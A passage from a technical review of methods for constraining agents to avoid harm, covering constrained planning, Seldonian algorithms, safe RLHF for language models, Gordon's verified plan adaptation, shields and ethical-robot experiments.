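The extra work in each round grows in proportion to the number of constraints, and in practice the constraints saved time. Scerri and colleagues pooled ten constraints from all the users and applied them to the meeting problem, which had 2,760 states. The constraints ruled out 1,180 states and cut the average number of usable actions in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. Computing a policy took 28% less time, and 53% less on an enlarged problem with 4,400 states. Scerri and colleagues did not measure whether the constraints prevented mistakes.

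### What the proof establishes

The first part of the correctness proof shows that an agent following the computed policy from a given state has zero probability of breaking a forbidding constraint if and only if $F$ is false in that state. It uses induction on the number of steps between a state and the nearest violation. The second part shows that the agent is certain to meet every requirement if and only if $N$ contains all of them.

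Both results apply to the designer's model. For the forbidding constraints, the exact probabilities don't matter, because $F$ depends only on which next states are possible. The guarantee still holds if the designer thinks a wheel slips 10% of the time and it really slips 30% of the time, but it may not hold if the designer left out the possibility of slipping.

The requiring constraints are stricter than the table suggests. A robot that must reach its charger, and whose attempts to move succeed 90% of the time, will get there with probability 1 if it keeps trying, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that it arrives. Scerri and colleagues chose to count this as a failure. By that standard, a rescue robot whose grip sometimes slips could never satisfy a requirement to rescue someone, even with unlimited attempts. The requiring constraints are therefore a poor fit for the inaction clause,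 at least for physical robots.

If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the agent obeys the prohibition, although a designer can reverse that order. The agent can detect the conflict from its stored values and warn the user. The published ordering compares sets of requirements by whether one contains the other, so it doesn't rank an action that meets only requirement A against one that meets only requirement B.

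### When every action carries some risk

Waiting isn't perfectly safe either. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody trips over the parked robot and gets hurt, and the constraint forbids any state in which the robot has injured someone. Then $F$ is true for both waiting and driving through, so no action is permitted.

The algorithm doesn't record how likely a violation is, so the two actions tie on $F$. If no requirements separate them, the agent chooses by expected reward. Because the constraint has replaced the penalty, driving through with four batches earns 60 points and waiting earns 40. The robot therefore drives through the crowd, although this is 1,000 times more dangerous than waiting. The agent could warn its user first, but it can't use the ranking to choose the safer action.

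The Electric Elves could mostly avoid this problem because their constraints concerned things Friday controlled. In the model, delaying a meeting always changed its scheduled time, so a constraint could guarantee that Friday never moved one to noon. Few of a robot's actions among people have such certain effects.

The obvious fix is to replace the limit of zero with a small probability of harm. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per trip, the robot may wait but may not drive through. Someone has to choose both the limit and the period it covers. A robot that makes 20 trips a day, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, has about a 52% chance of hurting at least one person within a year.

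A threshold also gives the robot no reason to reduce risk that is already below the limit. If the limit allows both a risk of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 10,000, the robot will take the larger risk for a single extra point of reward. A designer who wants to avoid this needs a penalty on risk as well as a limit.

### Seldonian algorithms

The calculations above assume that the probabilities are known. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) deals with the more common case, in which an algorithm has to estimate them from data. In one example, a user wants a robot controlled by a neural network to obey Asimov's First Law, but can't restrict the robot to safe networks because nobody knows which ones are safe.

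A penalty doesn't solve this, partly because its weight is hard to choose. In a simulated hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues wanted to keep the average bias in predictions about two groups of applicants below 0.1. The right weight was about 4.9, but finding it took far more data than a real user would have. A user can more easily say how much bias is acceptable than what weight will keep it at that level.

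They therefore put the constraint on the learning algorithm. Let $D$ be the training data, $a(D)$ the policy that algorithm $a$ produces from it, and $g$ a measure of bad behaviour that the user chooses, where anything above zero is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. In the Stanford News article *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*, Thomas acknowledges that the field is still far from guaranteeing Asimov's laws.

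Suppose a policy is acceptable if its chance of injuring someone on a given day is at most 0.1%, and $\delta$ is 5%. The formula then means that if one collected fresh data and trained a new policy many times, at most about 5% of the policies would exceed the 0.1% limit. The 5% is not the robot's chance of injuring someone, because the formula doesn't restrict how dangerous the policies over the limit could be. In the worst case, where those policies are certain to injure someone, the overall chance of an injury on a given day is about 5.1%.

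A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to find a promising policy and the second to calculate a cautious upper estimate of $g$ for that policy. If the estimate is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old policy or collect more data.

The split prevents the algorithm from testing many policies until one passes by luck. If it tested 20 unsafe policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Statistical bounds that hold for any distribution may need an impractical amount of data, so many versions use methods with approximate guarantees, such as Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues call these versions "quasi-Seldonian".

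One test of the Seldonian algorithm used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm learned how much insulin a patient should inject before a meal, under the constraint that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data.

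The penalty failed here for a different reason than in the hospital corridor. The standard algorithm chose whichever policy looked best on limited data, and some of those policies looked good only by chance. The Seldonian algorithm used both a constraint and a statistical test, so the comparison doesn't show how much a penalty would have improved with a similar test.

The guarantee also depends on the future resembling the data. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an earlier extension by Chandak and colleagues to environments that change over time, and addresses the case of an agent that has to work with unfamiliar teammates.

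### Limits on language models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) score helpfulness and harmfulness separately. They maximise the helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit, then run a Seldonian safety test on separate data. During training they use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harmfulness, which makes the model more likely to pass the test. They report that the method, applied to three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, produced safe models with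 high probability.

"Safe" here means that the average learned cost is within the limit. A high reward can't offset the cost of a harmful answer, but the negative costs of harmless answers can. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero. The cost model also learns only from comparisons of which answer is more harmful. Adding the same amount to every cost leaves these comparisons unchanged, so they aren't enough to establish that zero separates acceptable answers from harmful ones.

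*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as something that may continue indefinitely, and proves that its two algorithms converge to the best policy within the limit. These "primal-dual" algorithms turn the limit, which the user chooses, back into a penalty and adjust its weight automatically, raising it when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm is below the limit. Such problems usually count later harm for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm 100 steps into the conversation counts for about 37% of the same harm at the start.

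Another approach starts from a policy already known to be safe. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the user sets a risk tolerance, such as a 5% chance of breaking a constraint. The method then caps how many times more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any given action. If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new one would take it 20% of the time, a cap of 3 holds it to about 3%. Data from the safe policy determines how high the cap can go while keeping the average risk within the tolerance. The user can change the tolerance later without retraining either policy.

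Prinster and colleagues tested this method on tasks that included answering medical questions and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. The method needs a safe policy to start from and an environment that doesn't change between collecting the data and using it. It also can't discover a good action that the safe policy would never take, because it multiplies the safe policy's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

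## Keeping a proved constraint while the agent learns

A Seldonian algorithm tests a new policy on data before anybody uses it, but the test can only limit the chance of accepting a bad one. Gordon (later Gordon-Spears) wanted agents that keep changing their plans after deployment to prove, after every change, that the properties their users had chosen still held. She calls agents "Asimovian" if they can do this reasonably quickly.

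Gordon cites a 1991 newspaper report as an example of an adaptation that went wrong. When New York's electric utilities ran short of power, AT&T tried to help by connecting its generators to the local grid. The grid overloaded, AT&T lost power, and its regional communications network broke down. The failure spread to other networks, including air traffic control, and stopped air travel nationwide. People made that change by hand, but Gordon expected software to make more and more such changes.

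### Verify, deploy, learn, verify again

Gordon's agents follow finite-state plans, like those of the two rovers and the lander. Engineers can write the first plan, or an evolutionary algorithm can find it in simulation by making random changes to many plans and keeping the best ones. Before deployment, a model checker tests the plan, and somebody repairs it if it fails. When conditions change after deployment, the agent makes one small change to its plan and runs the check again. If the new plan fails, the agent can drop the change and try another, or keep it and repair the plan another way.

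Gordon leaves the repair step to later work. Without it, the agent can always return to its old plan, which satisfied the constraints but may no longer suit current conditions.

The rovers and the lander must preserve the invariance property P1 (the ferry rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting) and the response property P2 (whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives).

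The three machines can share one joint plan or each have their own. In the joint plan, the label on each arrow is a set of joint actions. A joint action consists of one action per machine. The rovers have two actions each and the lander has three, so there are 12 joint actions.

Rechecking the joint plan after every change could be slow, so Gordon looked for kinds of change that can never break a property. The agent could make those changes without a recheck.

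### Removing behaviour is always safe

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander removes "transmit" from the actions it may take. One arrow from its transmitting state required the lander to transmit while the ferry rover received, so that arrow disappears. Another arrow, which loops back to the same state, applied when the ferry rover delivered and the lander either transmitted or paused. It now applies only when the ferry rover delivers and the lander pauses. Gordon calls the first change *deleting* an arrow and the second *specialising* it.

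Let $\mathcal{L}(S)$ be the set of runs that plan $S$ permits, where a run is an infinite sequence of actions. Write $S \models P$ if property $P$ is true of all of them. Deleting or specialising arrows can remove runs but never add any, so for the new plan $S'$,

$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S)$$

If $P$ was true of every run in the larger set, it is true of every run in the smaller one, so $S' \models P$. This holds for any $P$ and any number of states in the plan. The lander can therefore stop transmitting without rechecking P1, P2 or any other property already proved.

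However, an agent that only removes behaviour can't learn to do anything new. For that, it has to *add* an arrow or *generalise* one by letting more actions follow it. Both changes can introduce new runs that nobody has checked.

Many useful changes combine the two, by taking an action off one arrow and putting it on another arrow from the same state. The most cautious version is *stay*: where the agent used to move to another state, it now remains where it is. These are Gordon's results for a single plan, including a joint one:

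| Change to the plan | Invariance ("never") | Response ("whenever… eventually") |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow, specialise an arrow, or delete an action | Safe | Safe |
| Delete or specialise one arrow, then generalise another | Safe | Not guaranteed |
| Stay | Safe | Not guaranteed |
| Delete or specialise one arrow, then add another | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Add an arrow, generalise an arrow, or add an action | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

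"Not guaranteed" means that the agent has to check, not that the property will fail.

An invariance property depends only on which actions can ever occur, not on their order. If the agent moves an action to an existing arrow, the action was already possible in that state and the arrow's destination was already reachable, so the change can't make a forbidden action possible. A new arrow, however, may lead to a previously unreachable part of the plan where a forbidden action can occur.

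### How *stay* breaks a response property

Response properties do depend on order. Gordon's counterexample uses the property $\Box(a \rightarrow \Diamond d)$. Suppose $a$ means that somebody calls for help and $d$ means that the robot helps. The robot starts up (action $b$) and enters a waiting state. While nothing happens (action $e$), it stays there. A call moves it to another state, from which it always eventually helps.

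Now the robot applies *stay*, moving $a$ from the outgoing arrow to the loop. The new plan permits the run

$$b, a, a, a, a, \dots$$

in which the person keeps calling and the robot keeps waiting. Every action in this run was possible before, so all the "never" properties survive, but the response property fails.

For the First Law, this means that "do not injure", read as an invariance property, is preserved under more kinds of learning than "do not allow harm", read as a response property. An agent can make a moderately useful set of changes without risking "do not injure", but only changes that remove behaviour have a general guarantee of preserving "do not allow harm".

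### When removal makes a property empty

That last guarantee can hold even if the plan has no response to a call for help. Suppose the robot deletes the arrow for $a$ instead of moving it to the loop. The only run left is $b, e, e, e, \dots$, in which nobody ever calls, so the response property is true and the theorem holds. But people can still call for help, and when somebody does, the plan has no next state for the robot. Gordon's definition counts only infinite sequences as runs, so a sequence that breaks off after a call doesn't count as a violation.

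The problem is that the robot doesn't control the call it has deleted. Gordon's notation doesn't distinguish an agent's own actions from those of others, a distinction she says she left out for simplicity. She does assume that learning keeps each plan *complete*, meaning that the plan gives a next state for anything the other agents might do. If a designer enforces this, the robot can delete only its own choices, not the call. The theorem doesn't require completeness, and Gordon didn't enforce it in her experiments.

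In the extreme case, the agent deletes so much that no runs remain. The plan then satisfies every property, including contradictory ones, much as the empty plan satisfied every *dont-disturb* constraint. Gordon says the learner needs to check for this and that she was working on a fast way to do it. But checking that some run remains wouldn't detect the problem with the robot that has no next state after a call, because its plan still has one run.

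### Separate plans

When each machine has its own plan, every change in the table except the first loses its guarantees, including those for invariance. The first keeps its guarantees because removing behaviour from one machine's plan can only remove joint behaviour. The machines therefore never need to assemble the joint plan.

The lander's plan shows why *stay* loses its guarantee. Suppose the far rover is collecting, the ferry rover is in its receiving state and the lander is in its transmitting state. In the next step the far rover delivers, the ferry rover receives and the lander transmits. Under the original plans, the ferry rover then moves to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state, ready for the samples.

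If the lander applies *stay* to that arrow, it remains in its transmitting state while the ferry rover still moves to its delivering state. Gordon points out that this combination of states was previously unreachable. P1 can fail at the next step, because the ferry rover can only deliver and the lander may transmit again.

In a joint plan, *stay* would have held all three machines in place, but here one machine changed its plan while the others still relied on its old behaviour. Generalising an arrow causes a similar problem. An arrow exists in the joint plan only if the machines' separate arrows all permit the same joint action, so allowing one more action in one machine's plan can create a new joint arrow.

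### Checking only what changed

When a change isn't guaranteed to preserve the constraint, Gordon tries to avoid repeating the whole check. Suppose three machines have 45 states each and share 12 joint actions. The table for their joint plan has $45^3 \times 12 = 1{,}093{,}500$ entries. If one machine changes where it goes from one state after one joint action, at most $45^2 = 2{,}025$ of those entries need updating.

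The model checker can also start its search from the changed entries, because the agent has already verified everything before them. This works for invariance properties and for properties that refer to later events, such as "every trigger has a later response", but not for properties that refer to earlier ones, such as "every delivery has an earlier request".

Gordon has a much faster test for generalising an arrow in a single or joint plan, which means adding actions to the set that already follows the arrow. For an invariance property, the agent only has to check that none of the new actions is forbidden. Gordon notes the resemblance to Weld and Etzioni's planner, which also checks a new action before adding it.

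For a response property, $z$ has to pass two tests:

1. No action in $z$ is a trigger.
2. If every action in $y$ is a response, every action in $z$ is a response too.

The second test is needed because some runs may have relied on this arrow for their response. If even one action in $y$ is not a response, no run can have relied on the arrow, because a run that took that action had to get its response elsewhere.

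The test never passes a plan that breaks the property, but it can reject one that doesn't. For example, if the response also occurs later in the plan, losing it here doesn't break the property. The test doesn't check that later part of the plan, so it rejects the change.

### The timing experiments

Gordon measured these savings on randomly generated plans for three agents with 12 joint actions. Each agent's plan had either 25 or 45 states. She tested five invariance properties and five response properties, with six sets of plans for each, making 30 runs for each type of property. These are the average times after the agents generalised one arrow in their joint plan:

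| Property and method | 25 states each | 45 states each |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance, full recheck | 0.024 seconds | 0.205 seconds |
| Invariance, fast test | 0.000001 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| Response, full recheck | 97 seconds | 2,871 seconds |
| Response, fast test | 0.000007 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

For response properties and the larger plans, the fast test was almost half a billion times faster. Plan size made no real difference to its speed because the test examines a single arrow.

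Part of this difference arises because the full check kept searching after it found a violation. At the larger size it found an average of 12,553 violations per run, each of which set off a further search. An agent that only needs to know whether to reject a change could stop at the first violation. Restarting the search from the changed part of the plan took about 2,424 seconds on this task, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the full check.

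The fast response test also made many mistakes. Gordon reports that 33% of its predictions were false errors at the smaller size and 50% at the larger. It rejected about 22 of the 30 changes at each size. If her percentages refer to all 30 runs, 15 of the rejections at the larger size were unnecessary. She responds that the test is fast enough for an agent to try many changes in turn until one passes. That seems reasonable if the agent has many other useful changes to try, but it may not help an agent with a broken part and only one way to work around it.

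The way Gordon built the plans probably increased the number of false errors. She made the plans satisfy the response properties by removing every trigger, so at the start there was nothing to respond to. Losing a response can't break the property in such a plan, but the fast test rejects the change anyway. The experiments therefore measure speed well but provide little evidence of how often the test would be wrong for a robot that regularly has to respond to something.

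Gordon's methods don't cover plans with probabilities or responses with deadlines. She also assumes that agents make one change at a time and leaves open whether the fast methods would still save time on a batch of changes.

### Proving a set of choices in advance

Reinforcement learning makes many small changes, so rechecking after each one is unattractive even when the check is fast. Later researchers mostly avoided rechecking by proving a set of choices safe in advance and letting the agent learn only which of them to prefer. This works because of Gordon's theorem about removal. If every run that the set permits is safe, so is every run of a policy that chooses from the set.

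In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer applied this idea to physical systems, using a method they call justified speculative control. Their main example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which must follow another car without hitting it. Their model describes the cars' motion with differential equations and specifies when the controller may speed up or slow down. A theorem prover shows that no permitted sequence of choices can lead to a crash.

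Two monitors then run while the car learns. One lists the actions that the proof covers in the present situation. The other compares the cars' last movement with the equations. As long as the movement matches the equations, the learner may choose only from the listed actions. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies to the situation, and the learner may try anything. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the car stays safe during and after learning.

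Fulton and Platzer tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting positions. After 100,000 training steps, the policy from ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 of them, while the policy from their method never crashed. But their policy fell behind and lost track of the car in front from 12,375 positions, about 96% of the total. The proof covers only crashes, and dropping back is always permitted. Their policy neither crashed nor fell behind from 473 positions, compared with 72 for ordinary learning. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary learning, but by their own figures it fell behind more often.

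They also tried an environment that didn't match the model, in which the gap between the cars suddenly shrank 5% of the time. After the same amount of training, the method crashed from 5 starting positions, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning, though no theorem guarantees this result. As the disturbances became more frequent, the method crashed from more positions, reaching 41 when the gap shrank half the time. Rewarding the learner for returning to situations the model described reduced this to 34.

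### Several models, each with its own proof

Losing the guarantee whenever the model is wrong is a serious weakness, because a guarantee would be most useful in an unfamiliar situation. A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own controller and proof. The agent discards any candidate that an observation contradicts, and at every step it may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.

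Suppose a robot sees an obstacle that may be standing still or moving in a circle. At first it has to keep clear of the whole circle. Once it sees the obstacle stay put when the circular-motion model predicted movement, it can discard that model and pass closer. Gordon's scheme would require a recheck for this new behaviour, but here none is needed because the less restrictive controller was proved safe before deployment.

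Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with what they call verification-preserving model updates. Each one changes the equations, the controller and the proof together. One update makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, makes the controller stay away from the circle, and adds the necessary steps to the proof. Another allows for a disturbance in the system's motion and adjusts the controller's safety margins to match.

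The agent stays safe if at least one of the original candidate models is accurate, even if it doesn't know which one, and if it has an action that is safe under every remaining model. The second condition becomes harder to meet as designers add more models. For example, a robot that must allow for obstacles moving in any direction at any speed may have no safe action.

On a cruise-control task with an unknown error in the acceleration, the 2019 method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and it earned more reward. Fulton and Platzer translated the safety checks into Python by hand for these simulations, so the program they ran was not fully verified.

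### Shields that change their own rules

A *shield* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that would break a specification. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses shields built from a list of assumptions about the environment and a list of guarantees that the agent must keep as long as the assumptions hold. The paper addresses what happens when an assumption turns out to be false.

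In one example, an agent controls a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off, because running it could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, neither choice satisfies both rules, and an ordinary shield has no defined behaviour.

The adaptive shield repairs the specification in stages. A program that learns logical rules from examples first weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. A second program then checks whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees. It can't, so the first program also weakens a guarantee, which no longer requires the pump to run at high water if methane is present. The second program then computes a new shield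 from the repaired specification. The specifications use a restricted form of temporal logic, so this is fast enough to do while the system is in use.

This repair changes the property, whereas Gordon had in mind changing the plan until it satisfied the property. The new guarantee is never stricter than the old one, so the agent may follow its rules while the mine floods. That may be the right choice, but the logic alone doesn't determine whether it is. Dropping the methane rule would also have removed the conflict, but Georgescu and colleagues keep that rule because they assume that running the pump when methane is present is the greater danger.

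The agents trained in a simulated mine where the two dangers never coincided, and were then tested in one where they could. With the adaptive shield, the agents obeyed the repaired rules in every test episode. Agents with a fixed shield, which enforced both original rules wherever possible, broke the repaired rules at least once in every episode because the shield allowed any action when the rules conflicted. They earned slightly more reward, with an average score of −747 compared with −765 for agents with the adaptive shield.

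In the second example, the Atari game *Seaquest*, the adaptive shield did not have to weaken any guarantee. The agent steers a submarine that must never run out of oxygen. In testing, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the designers had assumed. The shield detected this and sent the submarine up for air sooner, so weakening an assumption made the shield stricter. The submarine never ran out of oxygen in testing, whereas with a fixed shield it ran out in every episode. The agent's average score still fell from about 225 in training to 59, partly because faster oxygen loss left less time to score points.

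Some assumptions can't trigger a repair. To guarantee that high water will always go down eventually, the mine's designers have to assume that the methane will clear for at least two steps at some point. However long the methane lasts, it might still clear later, so the shield never observes a violation. Georgescu and colleagues suggest warning an engineer if the methane has lasted a long time.

### From small automata to neural networks

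The agents in the mine and the submarine are neural networks, and none of Gordon's operators applies to them directly. Her operators work on plans stored as tables, where the agent can change one entry and determine exactly which behaviour this affects. A neural policy instead computes each action from sensor readings using many weights, and one training step usually adjusts most of them. This can add and remove behaviours throughout the policy, so there is no reason to expect the new set of runs to lie inside the old one. A shield avoids this problem because it checks only the proposed action and ignores the weights, but it needs a model of the environment.

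Proving properties of the network itself is harder. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main methods and finds that those that handle more complex properties generally scale less well. One approach divides the robot's surroundings into a finite set of states that a model checker can search. This can handle complex temporal properties, but the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable, and a finite model is often unrealistic.

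*Reachability analysis* instead calculates a region that contains every position the robot could reach. If the region contains no dangerous positions, the robot is safe. The calculation has to overestimate the region, and the overestimates can build up from step to step until the region includes dangerous positions the robot would never reach. Like Gordon's fast test, the method may then fail to approve a safe policy. Methods that track these regions through the network have mostly worked on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

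A third approach looks for a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state. The number is negative in the safe region, and proving safety means showing that the robot can never cross from negative to positive. This approach scales better and suits "never" properties, but it can't express most response properties. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier function. That network must also be checked, because training on examples doesn't guarantee that it is correct everywhere.

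Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only fairly small networks with simple structures, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have barely begun to verify. Researchers are now actively studying how to repair neural networks, which Gordon left for later. Most of that work concerns classifiers, generative models and policies with a fixed list of actions, and Manganaris and colleagues say that repairing the policy of a robot moving through the physical world will need new techniques.

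## Acting to prevent harm: the inaction clause in robots and simulations

Two duties to prevent harm can conflict, unlike two rules about what a robot must not do, both of which it can obey by standing still. For example, if two children are walking towards different ponds, the robot may only have time to reach one child.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) contrasts a prohibition with a duty to prevent harm. Its simulated agent moves on a bridge and must not push anyone off, but must also rescue anyone who is drowning. The agent can obey the prohibition by controlling its own movements, while rescuing someone requires it to change what would otherwise happen. The duty to rescue is also harder to word, because an agent that always reaches people before they drown isn't necessarily reaching them as quickly as possible.

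### Vigilance

Weld and Etzioni called an agent *vigilant* if it prevents a human from harming herself. Computers already do this in a primitive way when they ask whether you really want to delete all your files. To go further, Weld and Etzioni suggested adding an argument to *dont-disturb* and *restore* that names the people or agents whose actions the constraint covers:

$$\textit{dont-disturb}(\text{self}, C) \qquad \textit{dont-disturb}(\text{Sam}, C) \qquad \textit{dont-disturb}(\text{everyone}, C)$$

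With "self", the constraint means what it meant before. With "Sam", the agent tries to stop Sam from breaking the constraint, and with "everyone", it tries to stop anyone from doing so. The matching versions of *restore* make the agent clean up after Sam or after everyone.

They raised three objections to their own idea. First, the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so its tidying may undo their work. If Sam uncompresses a file to edit it, the agent can't tell when he has finished and may compress it again while he is still typing. Second, users would probably find such an agent extremely annoying. Third, an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether somebody is about to do something dangerous.

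With the inaction clause, the empty plan no longer satisfies the constraint if Sam is about to delete his only copy of a paper, so there may be no plan that satisfies it. Weld and Etzioni avoid this problem by asking the agent only to "attempt" to prevent the deletion, but they leave open how much effort counts as an attempt. They gave no formal definition of the longer constraints.

### The consequence engine

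Twenty years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tried a version of the inaction clause on real robots. Their main component is a consequence engine, a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. It repeats four steps:

1. Take the current position and heading of the robot and of everyone else.
2. Simulate each action the robot could carry out next.
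3. Give each result one danger score for the robot and one for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Apply a rule to the scores, and pass the result to the robot's controller.

In their example, a human is about to walk into a hole, and the robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
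| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the human. Here the robot moves ahead right, because a slow collision is better for the human than a fall.

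This rule merges the two halves of the First Law. The robot would cause the collision but only allow the fall, yet the rule scores both on the same scale. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may sometimes violate "may not injure" to prevent a worse harm. Few people would object to a bump in this case, but the same rule would have the robot break somebody's leg to save them from a fatal fall. The rule also puts no limit on what the robot sacrifices. If an action lowers the human's danger from 1 to 0 but destroys the robot, the robot still chooses it.

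An account on Robohub describes the engine as a governor that runs alongside the controller and only blocks bad actions, so it can produce a rescue only if the controller's options already include one. Winfield and colleagues made sure they did by having the engine test a grid of 30 destinations, covering one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could look 10 seconds ahead for all 30. Testing twice as many destinations in the same time would have halved how far ahead it could look.

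### One robot in danger, then two

The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a virtual square with 60 cm sides. The rescuer got the positions of the other robots from a tracking system and had the position of the hole in its software. A second e-puck played the human. It couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it turned away from obstacles, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way.

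On its own, the rescuer always avoided the hole. With one "human" in danger, it left its route, deflected the other robot and then carried on to its goal. It succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't report how many there were.

They then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved both in 3, only one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

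The engine rated the two rescues equally, so the rescuer tried to carry out both and arrived too late for either. The engine also started afresh every half second, without taking into account that the rescuer had already moved towards one robot. Winfield's blog post *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014) describes one failed run as showing "really great dithering". The successes came from noise in the robots' starting positions and times, which sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one robot first. After saving that one, the rescuer occasionally had time to save the other.

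The failure resembles Speedy's in *Runaround*, except that two rescues are balanced instead of an order and a danger. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "paralysis", a related fault in robot planners. If two options are nearly equal and committing to either carries a small penalty, waiting one more moment looks slightly better every time the planner recalculates. That delay can itself allow harm, which the inaction clause forbids.

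Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. This is a good reason to reject a rule that always favours one kind of victim, but a weaker reason to reject choosing at random which robot to rescue and sticking with that choice, which favours nobody. The rescuer never failed when only one robot was in danger, so a random choice would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs.

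### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two Nao humanoid robots, each about 60 cm tall. They added an "ethical layer" on top of one robot's ordinary controller, and the other robot played the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, one of them designated as dangerous. Both robots stopped automatically when they came within 0.5 metres of each other, so the robot with the ethical layer had to save the "human" by walking into its path.

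About once a second, the rescuer works out which table the human is heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then considers going to A, to B, or to one of three points along the human's predicted path, leaving out any point it can't reach first. The layer simulates each option and converts the human's final distance from the danger, $d$ metres, into a safety score:

$$I = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

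The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. The robot gets a score from the same formula. If the human's score is above 0.75, meaning the human ends up more than about 36 cm away, the layer ranks the option by the robot's safety and by whether it follows the human's order. Otherwise, the layer ranks it by the human's score alone.

| Situation | What the robot did |
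|---|---|
| Its own goal is the dangerous table | Went to the safe table |
| The human orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | Stopped the human, then went to its own goal |
| The same, after the human orders it to the other table | Stopped the human, then obeyed |

Vanderelst and Winfield used the same program in all four experiments and plotted five runs of each. The results fit Asimov's ranking of the three laws, but the scoring formula doesn't guarantee that ranking. An option that lets the human reach the danger always scores slightly above zero. A rescue that requires the robot to disobey an order and end up at the dangerous spot can score below zero, in which case the robot would let the human come to harm. The fourth experiment didn't test this case, because the robot could disobey and rescue the human without reaching the dangerous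 table.

The layer overrides the controller only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevents constant switching over small differences. With two people in equal danger, the two best rescues might score too close together for the layer to enforce either. Vanderelst and Winfield tested only one "human" at a time.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the formula with a ranked list of comparisons that starts with the human's distance from danger, which closes the loophole. They also explain that a layer that can only veto actions can't satisfy the inaction clause, because rejecting both "go to A" and "go to B" doesn't save anyone if neither action was a rescue. Proposing every point on a grid, as in 2014, would be impractical in most places. Their layer therefore has its own planner,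 which generates interception points only when all the ordinary options leave the human too close to danger. They describe one run of each experiment, which they say is representative, and they used model checking on the decision-making component.

The rescuer's task is easy in all this work. In the 2017 experiments, the "human" walked in a straight line at 3 cm per second, and the rescuer could move at 8 cm per second. A real person walks at more than a metre per second and can step around a small robot.

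### Pointing instead of blocking

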